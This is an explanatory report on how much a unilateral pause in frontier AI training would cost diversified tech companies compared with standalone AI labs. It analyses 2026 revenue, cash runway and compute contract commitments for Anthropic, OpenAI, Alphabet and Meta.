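# Why pause costs differ for diversified tech giants and standalone AI labs

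## What does it mean for an AI developer to pause, and what would it lose?

A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the limit of what existing models can do. The best-known American ones are Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A developer pauses when it decides to temporarily stop training or releasing more capable models, while still selling the ones it already has.

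According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. The heads of the largest developers also said that none of them could slow down alone. How true that is depends partly on their finances, which differ a good deal. Some of these developers belong to companies that get their income mainly from advertising or office software, while others have little to sell except their models.

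### How a developer makes and sells a model

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text, code and images through a neural network, which learns to predict what comes next. In November 2025 Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1bn. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers also train models to behave safely, but a model still in development may not have finished that training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

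Customers pay by subscription or by use. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. A developer sells one model while it trains the next, so pausing training takes nothing away from current customers, but the developer loses business later, when rivals have better models.

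### Four kinds of pause

A developer can pause by not starting a new large pre-training run. It can still improve its existing model with more reinforcement learning and release the result, so customers might not notice the pause for months.

A developer can stop reinforcement learning. A newly pre-trained model is hardly a product, so this blocks the developer's next release. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days before 1 October 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

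A developer can pause by finishing a model and not releasing it. By then it has spent nearly all the development money, so it saves very little, and it gives up sales it could have made immediately. Its researchers may keep using the model, in which case progress inside the company need not slow at all.

A developer can also stop all of these at once, which saves the most money but loses the most ground to competitors. Amodei's promise on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", could mean any of the four. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes no date or threshold from him.

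Any of these pauses is unilateral if the developer's rivals continue. Whether they continue matters at least as much as the kind of pause, because most of the expected loss comes from customers switching to a rival's newer model.

### The two groups of developers

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are diversified companies that develop frontier models but earn most of their profit from other businesses. Alphabet took in $127.6bn in the third quarter of 2026, about $82bn of it from advertising and $30.7bn from its cloud division, according to Arab48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026). Meta also sells advertising, and Microsoft sells Windows, Office and Azure cloud services.

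OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs. Their income comes almost entirely from their models, and their growth depends on outside capital. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, attributes "substantially all of our revenue" to AI. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, younger firms started by former OpenAI executives, are also standalone labs but much smaller. xAI, which SpaceX owns, falls between the standalone labs and the diversified tech giants.

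In December 2025, Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* distinguished the two groups by funding: OpenAI had no separate business to pay for its operations and had to borrow heavily, while Meta could do well even if it never built the best models. The distinction has since become less clear. Alphabet's investment exceeded the cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026, and the company sold $12.4bn of stock and $28.7bn of notes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The standalone labs' finances have also diverged. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports operating losses for that quarter of $10.9bn at OpenAI and $567m at Anthropic, which had revenue of about $17bn. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts sales through cloud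 partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Whether a company is diversified or standalone therefore indicates where its money comes from, but not how much is left at the end of the quarter.

### The financial terms

*Run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on a "half-trillion dollar revenue run rate", which matched four times the quarter's revenue. A Russian-language article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), reports that OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its run rate was about $50bn. OpenAI booked $10bn in that quarter, a pace of $40bn a year. Fast growth can explain the gap if the run rate reflects only the latest weeks. But a run rate becomes a year's revenue only if customers stay, and some may leave during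 a pause.

*Operating cash flow* is the cash that a business brings in after running costs and before investment in buildings and equipment. *Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Arab48 reports that Alphabet had operating cash flow of $42.29bn and capital expenditure of $51.36bn in the third quarter of 2026, so its free cash flow was about −$9.07bn. Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2bn for the same three months. A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative because accountants spread the price of a data centre over its years of use, while the company pays for it upfront.

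Accounts can also make a company's finances look worse than they are. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, but $72.4bn of that was an accounting charge on instruments that convert into shares, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). How long a company can pay its bills depends on its cash, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9bn.

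A *compute commitment* is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic, for instance, agreed to spend at least $110bn with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Diversified companies sign long contracts too. Alphabet's quarterly filing includes $1.08tn of commitments, some extending past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

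*Liquid funds* are cash and securities that a company can sell quickly. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic held $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, a total of $131.7bn. *Runway* is the number of months that liquid funds would last at a given monthly shortfall. For example, $60bn lasts 20 months if a company runs $3bn short each month. The calculation has to use the future shortfall, because a company with positive cash flow in one half-year has no shortfall to measure but may have larger bills coming. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone were due to reach about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity was in place, which it expected in December 2026.

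### The cost of a pause

The cost of a pause is the difference between how a developer would fare if it continued and how it would fare if it paused. Comparing a growing company's revenue before and during a pause would understate that cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which observers called a slowdown. If a pause kept such a company's revenue flat for a quarter, its accounts would show no decline, but it would have forgone nearly a third of its potential sales.

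The difference has four parts:

```
cost of a pause = margin lost during the pause
                + margin lost afterwards, through a weaker position
                + dearer finance
                − spending avoided
```

Margin here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. It is the right measure of the loss because a customer who leaves also stops using servers. For the standalone labs, the difference between lost revenue and lost margin may be small. On Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4bn on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28bn, so about 85 cents of every lost dollar of sales would have been lost margin. If the company has rented the servers on fixed terms, it loses the remaining 15 cents as well.

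The margin a developer loses after a pause is the hardest part of the cost to estimate and could easily be the largest. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a developer pausing alone "could lose years of work and its place at the frontier", but this is a judgement, and they don't estimate how likely it is. Yeni Şafak cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, which gives some indication of how quickly a lead could disappear. If that pace held, customers of a leading developer that stood still for four months could then get similar quality elsewhere for far less money. A two-week pause might reduce its margin very little. In a joint pause, this loss shrinks towards zero, at least if everyone who could catch up has joined.

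Finance becomes more expensive when lenders and investors offer worse terms. Two extra percentage points of interest on $50bn of debt would cost $1bn a year. A fall in the share price counts as a financing cost only to the extent that investors demand a higher return because the company now looks riskier or has to raise money in a hurry. Any part of the fall that reflects lower expected profits is already counted in the lost margin.

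These losses must be weighed against the money the company would save on renting chips, buying data and hiring staff. The size of that saving is uncertain even for Anthropic, which has just published a prospectus. Kahn puts its computing bill for research and development at $9.7bn in the first half of 2026, while The Indian Express gives $8.95bn for computing and infrastructure of every kind. The first figure should be part of the second but is larger, so either the two cover different things or one of them is wrong.

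Compute commitments are not among the four parts, and algebra shows why. Let M be the margin a company earns (with a subscript for each future), A the development spending that a pause would avoid, K the payments the company has already promised, and F the extra cost of finance.

```
continuing:   M_continue − A − K
pausing:      M_pause − F − K
difference:   (M_continue − M_pause) + F − A
```

K drops out because the company owes it either way, so a developer with $400bn of commitments does not lose $400bn by pausing. The commitments raise the cost of a pause only by shrinking A, because a company that has promised to pay for chips cannot save their rent by leaving them idle. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed at least $417bn since late 2025, and contracts that are planned or that it can cancel could nearly double the total. Savings would have to come mostly from those additional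 contracts. A company short of capacity has one other way to reduce the cost of the pause, which is to turn its training chips over to paying customers and earn a margin from them.

K cancels when one future is subtracted from the other, but the company still has to pay it every month. A pause that costs little in this comparison can therefore bankrupt a developer whose income falls while its promised payments rise.

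### Three ways to measure the loss

One can state the loss in dollars, as a share of the company's value, or as the number of months until the money runs out, and these measures can rank companies differently. In a hypothetical example, Broad, a diversified company, and Narrow, a standalone lab, each pause alone for a year.

| $bn unless stated | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost during the pause | 12 | 6 |
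| Margin lost afterwards, in today's money | 46 | 35 |
| Dearer finance | 0 | 2 |
| Spending avoided | −18 | −18 |
| **Cost of the pause** | **40** | **25** |
| Value of the company beforehand | 4,000 | 500 |
| Share of value lost | 1% | 5% |
| Liquid funds | 100 | 60 |
| Monthly cash balance while paused | +4 | −3 |
| Months until the money runs out | no limit | 20 |

Broad loses more dollars, so a government compensating both companies would owe Broad more. Narrow loses five times as large a share of its value, which is what its shareholders would feel. Only Narrow has a date by which it must raise money, cut its other costs or start selling something new, and that date depends heavily on how much it raised beforehand. With another $120bn in the bank, Narrow could last 60 months, but the pause would still cost it $25bn.

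The pause lengthens Narrow's runway. During training, Narrow had a shortfall of $4bn a month, which would have emptied its account in 15 months. Pausing saves it $1.5bn a month in development and loses it $0.5bn a month in margin. The shortfall therefore drops to $3bn a month, and the money lasts five months longer if those monthly sums hold. But a paused lab has a weaker case for new investment than a lab in the middle of training, which can usually ask investors for more money on the strength of its next model.

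Real standalone labs are worth much more than Narrow. Anthropic's offering price in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5tn, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI was raising money that month at a $1.25tn valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A $25bn loss would be about 1.7% of Anthropic's value and 2% of OpenAI's, not far from Broad's 1%. But investors pay those prices largely for models that do not exist yet, so a long unilateral pause would probably cost either lab much more than $25bn.

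## How much of each company's income depends on its newest models?

A unilateral pause could put nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's income at risk. Alphabet and Meta also earn money from frontier models, but neither publishes how much. The table gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars.

| Company | Total | AI models and products | Advertising | Cloud | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
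| Anthropic | 17.0 | substantially all | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | 10 | nearly all | small | – | – |
| Alphabet | 127.6 | not separated | 82.0 | 30.7 | 14.9 |
| Meta | 64.6 | not separated | 63.1 | – | 1.5 |

The Alphabet figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and "other" is what remains after advertising and cloud. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 and says they now bring in $3bn a year, about 6% of its run rate. Microsoft is missing because its accounts don't fit these columns. It sells its AI assistant, Copilot, largely as part of Office, and rents out other companies' models through Azure alongside ordinary servers.

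### The age of the models behind Anthropic's revenue

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Customers tend to move to the newest model available and might stay on it if no newer one were released, so a six-month pause would not necessarily cost Anthropic that revenue.

The share of a lab's revenue that comes from models under six months old measures how quickly customers switch to new models, not whether they would leave without them. Suppose a lab sells $1bn of AI a month, releases a model every four months, and all its customers switch to it on release day. The share is then 100%. If the lab stops releasing models and every customer stays, the share drops to zero six months after the last release, but revenue is still $1bn a month.

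Anthropic was also growing so fast that most of its revenue was new, whichever model it came from. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $4.73bn in the first quarter of 2026. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) gives a growth rate of 132% from the previous quarter, which implies revenue of about $2.0bn in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.56bn. Even if every customer from the end of 2025 had kept using the same old model and spending the same amount, 82% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have been business gained in the previous six months. The same calculation for the third quarter gives 72%. If most of the new business ran on new models, growth alone explains nearly all of the reported 80%.

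The 80% is more useful as a rough ceiling on the sales Anthropic would have lost by pausing earlier. If it had stopped releasing models at the end of 2025, it would probably have kept its $2.0bn a quarter for a while and missed some, but hardly all, of the further $9.5bn. Much of the early growth in 2026 came from Claude Code, a programming tool Anthropic had first released a year earlier, and companies would have kept discovering it. But newer models also made Claude Code better, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the demand was for the tool and how much was for the model inside it.

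How long customers would stay with an ageing model depends on the alternatives. Vercel, which hosts software for developers, found that freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on its platform in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Developers on Vercel seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay Anthropic's prices for work that needs a better one. These customers have good reason to leave once a rival's model is better, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long.

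Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express (2026). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would lose from a pause.

### How sales followed releases

In 2026, each of the standalone labs went through a period when customers were lukewarm about its newest models while rivals kept releasing better ones. These periods are probably the closest available evidence of what would happen to a lab that paused alone.

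Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, or 45% on the preliminary figure it gave investors. The Irish Times reports that Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst, calculated a steeper fall in the monthly figures, from 88% growth in February to 4% in September. The blogger thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to the models, saying that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

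There are several other explanations. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that companies had begun to limit what their engineers spent on AI, and that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, so the same amount of use brought in less money. The company also mentions a summer lull, although that is more typical of a mature business than of one growing this fast.

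The slowdown also looks larger in percentages than in dollars. Anthropic added $6.8bn of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4bn in the third, about a fifth less. Its revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, so it would have needed to add far more than $6.8bn in the third to keep the same percentage growth.

OpenAI's sales followed its releases more closely. Its revenue rose from $6.7bn in the second quarter to $10bn in the third, with a surge after the launch of GPT-6 in September. Its next model, GPT-6.2, had a mixed reception. At the end of November OpenAI's run rate was about $50bn, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (2026). That implies an outlook of around $62bn and a shortfall of about $1bn in sales each month. People familiar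 with the matter blamed GPT-6.2 for a large part of the shortfall. The $1bn estimate depends on the outlook, however, and a company preparing to sell shares may set itself ambitious targets.

Revenue didn't fall at either lab. Anthropic's grew more slowly, and OpenAI's stayed level for two months. So existing customers seem to keep paying for a while when a lab has nothing impressive to offer, and the early cost of a pause would be mostly lost growth. But two months is a short time, and both labs could still promise new releases. After Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, thezvi expected a strong fourth quarter. A lab in an open-ended pause couldn't promise its customers a new release to wait for.

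A new model can also bring in revenue by being cheaper. Anthropic lowered its prices with a model launched in November 2025, and quarterly growth then rose from 48% to 132%. A paused lab could still cut the price of an existing model to keep customers, but it would earn less from each of them unless they used the model much more.

### The $70bn that became $50bn

Press reports in late September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70bn, but in October the company told investors that it was almost $50bn. The higher figure came mainly from an attempt to match the way Anthropic counts revenue, according to a source quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

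The higher figure included OpenAI's sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts its own sales of this kind in full, while OpenAI normally leaves them out of its run rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites a slightly different account, in which the extra revenue came from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. In both accounts, the higher figure included money that partners collected from customers.

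The choice of method affects OpenAI much more than Anthropic. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through its cloud partners, and it pays them about 16% of what it earns that way. Subtracting these payments would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, whereas adding partner sales raised OpenAI's run rate by about 40%. The $50bn figure is better for estimating what OpenAI would lose in a pause, since OpenAI presumably never receives most of the other $20bn.

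### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no single customer accounted for more than 10%. Anthropic did not name the five (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). It depended more heavily on a few customers in 2025, when nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*).

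Anthropic's dependence on its top five customers is still shrinking. Customers outside the top five supplied 64% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and about 79% in the third, according to The Indian Express (2026). Those shares imply that the top five's spending rose from about $1.7bn to $3.6bn, while other customers' spending grew faster. Losing an average top-five customer would now cost Anthropic about 4% of its revenue.

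Some big customers are also competitors. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models and have recently been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. A customer with its own models can replace a paused lab's product more easily than a bank or a hospital can. Companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider may also find it easy to switch, because the same provider usually sells other developers' models. Sales through cloud providers made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

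In Anthropic's favour, some large customers have committed to minimum spending over one or more years. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago now spends $900, even counting those who left. But Anthropic kept releasing better models throughout that year, so we can infer little from this rate about how loyal those customers would be if the releases stopped.

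### Income that does not need a frontier model

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which relies on a different kind of AI from frontier models. When someone opens Instagram, a ranking model estimates how likely that person is to click on each available ad or buy the product, and Meta combines this estimate with the advertiser's bid to choose which ads to show. Meta trains these models on records of users' past behavior. It needs each estimate in a fraction of a second, and running a frontier model for every ad would be far too slow and expensive. Meta could keep improving its ranking models during a frontier pause.

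Meta (2026) reported that the number of advertisements it showed rose by 10% in the year to the third quarter and their average price by 14%. It credited AI with "substantial incremental advertising revenue" and said that its frontier research would take longer to pay off. According to TheWrap, Meta's advertising models and its AI-driven understanding of users contributed to a 15.7% rise in conversions, which are purchases and other actions that an advertiser wants. An early trial on Instagram that used large language models to work out users' preferences raised one type of conversion by 1%. The two results measure different things, and the trial's results may improve, but there's little sign so far that Meta's advertising income depends on frontier models.

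Meta took in $51.2bn in the third quarter of 2025, a year before it launched Muse Wonder, which it describes as its first frontier model.

No one outside Meta can calculate exactly how much of its income depends on its newest models. Its executives gave no separate figure for AI revenue. Nine million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools to create ads, and some of those tools may improve with each new Muse model.

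Alphabet's revenue from its newest models is harder to isolate. Search and related advertising brought in $63.35bn in the third quarter and YouTube advertising $11.2bn, and both businesses are much older than Google's Gemini models. Cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, which Alphabet attributed to AI infrastructure and services, ordinary cloud services and sales of its own chips, without saying how much each contributed. Only cloud customers who pay to use Gemini are directly buying a frontier model from Google, while those who rent servers may be storing payroll records or, like Anthropic, running a model that competes with Gemini. Revenue from consumer Gemini subscriptions is even harder to isolate because Alphabet includes it in its $14.9bn of other revenue.

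Alphabet's growth depends on AI more than its current income does. Its revenue rose by about $25.5bn from a year earlier, and about $15.6bn of that, or three-fifths, came from cloud. Shareholders who expect this growth to continue could lose more from a pause than one quarter's sales suggest. However, some of the growth comes from renting servers and selling chips, which Google could continue to do during a pause.

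Microsoft also sells AI together with older products, and its three broad reporting segments don't separate Copilot from Office or AI from the rest of Azure. A company that pays for Office with Copilot would probably keep Office if Copilot stopped improving, but Microsoft might find it harder to charge extra for the assistant.

### If model income fell by 30%

Suppose a unilateral pause lasts long enough to cut a developer's model income by 30%. Alphabet and Meta don't publish their model income, but their total non-advertising income can serve as an upper limit on their direct AI sales.

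| Company | Model income, $bn a quarter | Loss at 30%, $bn | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | 5.1 | 30% |
| OpenAI | 10 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Alphabet | at most 45.6 | at most 13.7 | at most 11% |
| Meta | at most 1.5 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.7% |

Alphabet's ceiling is far too high as an estimate, because it includes revenue from phones, YouTube subscriptions and all the servers that Google rents out. If Google's own models brought in a third of cloud revenue and no other revenue, Alphabet would lose $3.1bn, or 2.4% of its revenue, which is about the same in dollars as OpenAI's loss. For Microsoft, the share of revenue that comes from models can only be assumed. If it were a fifth, the company would lose 6% of its revenue.

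In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a $9.89bn charge for a legal settlement, about 20 times the most it could lose in this example, and still made an operating profit of $13.0bn. Anthropic, by contrast, would lose $5.1bn of revenue in a quarter like the one in which it had an operating loss of $567m.

### Is advertising a safe reserve?

One objection is that the example leaves out the most important risk to Google. A person who asks ChatGPT for a good dishwasher may not search for one on Google, and Google then has no chance to show an advertisement. If Google paused alone while rivals' chatbots kept improving, it could lose search income as well as model income.

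If Alphabet lost 30% of its cloud revenue, it would lose $9.2bn a quarter, the same amount as if search advertising fell by 14.5%. Even a moderate decline in search could easily cost Alphabet more than the direct loss of model sales.

There was no such decline in the third quarter of 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. Search revenue was 12% higher than a year before. OpenAI earns $3bn a year from advertising, about 1% of Google's current annualized search revenue, but it reached that level within a year of starting and plans to offer advertising more widely. Google can also lose users for some time without losing advertising revenue, because it can show more advertisements per search or earn more from each. YouTube's growth slowed from 13% to 9% in one quarter, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and chatbots are not an obvious substitute for watching videos.

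Existing chatbots can already recommend a dishwasher, and Google would face that competition whether or not it paused. Searches lost to chatbots therefore count toward the cost of a pause only if people would take them to a rival's better model but not to today's models. Google also has its own chatbot, the Gemini app, which has reached one billion users. It could keep improving how the app looks up prices and shops without training a more capable model.

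Meta seems less exposed than Google. People open Instagram to see their friends and watch videos, and a chatbot is a poor replacement for either. Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in the year to the third quarter. Meta could still lose money if advertisers moved their budgets to ChatGPT, or if a rival's AI produced much better ads than Meta's tools do.

The objection is strongest for a long unilateral pause by Google. Over a few months, search habits would probably change too slowly to cut Alphabet's income much, while a business that pays Anthropic by use can send its next request to another developer. Over several years, Google could lose part of its search business, perhaps permanently, whereas it could recover much more easily from a quarter or two of weak Gemini sales.

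## Which bills would still fall due during a pause?

A developer that pauses would keep paying for most of its computing. Anthropic rents its chips under long contracts, most of which require payment even if the chips go unused. Alphabet and Meta have already paid for much of their capacity, so halting training would mainly save them the cost of data centres and chips they have not yet ordered.

### How a compute contract works

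A developer usually reserves chips long before they are running. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Meanwhile, the supplier finds a site and power, installs the chips and hands over the capacity in stages. The supplier borrows much of the money against the developer's promise to pay, so it wants a long contract with few ways to cancel.

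AI labs often promise cloud providers a minimum amount of spending. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least a fixed sum with Google by July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in a draft prospectus quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). If the minimum applies only to the whole term, Anthropic could use fewer chips for six months and make up the spending later. If there is a minimum for each year, it would have to pay for the idle chips.

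Delivery conditions protect the buyer if the supplier is late. Nscale, a data centre company, bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. These conditions don't help a developer that stops training while the chips keep arriving on time.

Anthropic can leave its Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

### Anthropic's contracts

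The amounts below come from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, as compiled by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount, $bn | Runs until | Could Anthropic leave because of a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | 161.2 | five years per lease | No |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
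| Google | at least 114.5 | July 2033 | No |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | No |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | Only from undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | No |
| Lambda | 41.3 | 2034 | No |
| AMD | more than 20 | first chips in 2027 | No, but the dollar amount is not fixed |

Some of these contracts have grown quickly. The September draft that Reuters saw put the Google minimum at $111.1bn and the Microsoft minimum at $31.4bn. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the SpaceX contract began in May 2026 at $1.25bn a month, or nearly $45bn in all. The monthly payment is now due to reach about $3.1bn.

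SpaceX is the one very large supplier that Anthropic could leave at will, but not immediately. Either side can give 90 days' notice, but only once the contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic paused on 1 January 2027 and gave notice as early as it could, it would stop paying for some of the capacity at the end of April and for the rest at the end of June. It would save less than $6.2bn of the $18.6bn rent for those six months. If the pause began in July instead, Anthropic could give notice on the first day and save three months' rent, about $9.3bn, but in either case it would lose the chips.

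Anthropic can put off some of its rent payments to Broadcom by issuing up to $42bn of notes that convert into shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, so a pause that hurt sales could trigger the higher rate.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in autumn 2026 gave at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, ranging from $417bn to $900.9bn. The totals differ because they cover different things and because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

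| Published in 2026 | Total, $bn | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 518 | Six suppliers in the confidential draft |
| October | about 450 | Cloud agreements, apparently without the Broadcom leases |
| 26 October | 417 | Agreements signed, without capacity reserved for later |
| 26 October | up to 807 | Every contract in the table above, plus an estimate for later Google-designed chips |
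| Before 10 November | 895.4 | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases to 2045 |
| 10 November | 900.9 | The same total, amended |

Six companies account for the $518bn. The draft's figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom add up to $413.7bn. SpaceX's xAI, then at up to $84.5bn, and AMD, at $20bn, bring the sum to $518.2bn. Reuters reported that about 80% of Anthropic's total either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, and the first four contracts make up about the same share.

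The $450bn figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. The named contracts, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, total about $338bn, and the SpaceX contract would account for roughly the rest.

*Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) dates the $417bn of commitments to 31 December 2025, which is almost certainly too early. On that date Anthropic had $54.6bn of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2bn of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub, so it must have signed most of the $417bn later. The headline figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is the $417bn plus the $125bn to $150bn of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

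The $807bn total comes from the same reserved capacity. It combines $657bn from the eight contracts in the first table with another $150bn. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the total as a fixed liability, since it mixes minimums with maximums and estimates.

Anthropic's own total of $900.9bn is the best guide to what it has promised. It is at least $244bn more than the eight contracts combined, probably because it includes power and building agreements that run for up to 20 years. The total excludes another $150bn to $175bn in commitments without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

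For a company deciding whether to pause, the payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7bn falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6bn by the end of 2030. The first sum averages $5.9bn a month. If the second sum includes the first, payments from October 2027 to December 2030 average about $9.8bn a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $5.7bn a month. If a pause held revenue at that level, the company would owe its suppliers more than it took in, even before paying salaries.

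In December 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic planned its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. Anthropic has signed most of its contracts since then, which makes his statement less reassuring. A long unilateral pause could also be worse than the 10th percentile, because a demand forecast presumably assumes that the company keeps releasing models.

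### How much does OpenAI owe?

Press accounts put OpenAI's compute commitments at roughly $750bn to the end of the decade. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders cannot examine its individual contracts to determine how much of that is firm.

Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of how much of OpenAI's $750bn is firm. About 80% of Anthropic's $518bn was firm, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives 70% for a later group of seven contracts worth $630bn. At those proportions, between $525bn and $600bn of OpenAI's total would be firm. Spread evenly from October 2026 to December 2030, that would be $10bn to $12bn a month, more than twice OpenAI's monthly revenue at an annual run rate of $50bn.

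OpenAI may owe much less than this. Totals for AI infrastructure sometimes include money that partners will pay. Stargate, for example, is a $500bn building plan whose costs OpenAI expected to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The amount OpenAI is committed to paying would also be lower if it can cancel some contracts, or if some depend on a supplier finding power.

### Companies that own their data centres

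Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4bn in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's was $34.9bn. Anthropic spent only $482m on property and equipment in the first half of the year, because its suppliers buy most of the equipment and recover the cost through rent. Meta's figure includes some rent, since the company counts part of its payments on long leases as capital expenditure.

An owner pays no rent on a finished data centre, and shutting it down would save only electricity and upkeep. The easiest data centres to cancel are those the owner has not started building. If one is half-built, the owner owes contractors for the work they have done, and an empty shell is worth little. But chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, on Tully's figures, so the owner could finish the building, leave it empty and still avoid most of the expense. Whether it could cancel its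 chip orders depends on the supplier's terms and on whether another buyer wants its place in the queue.

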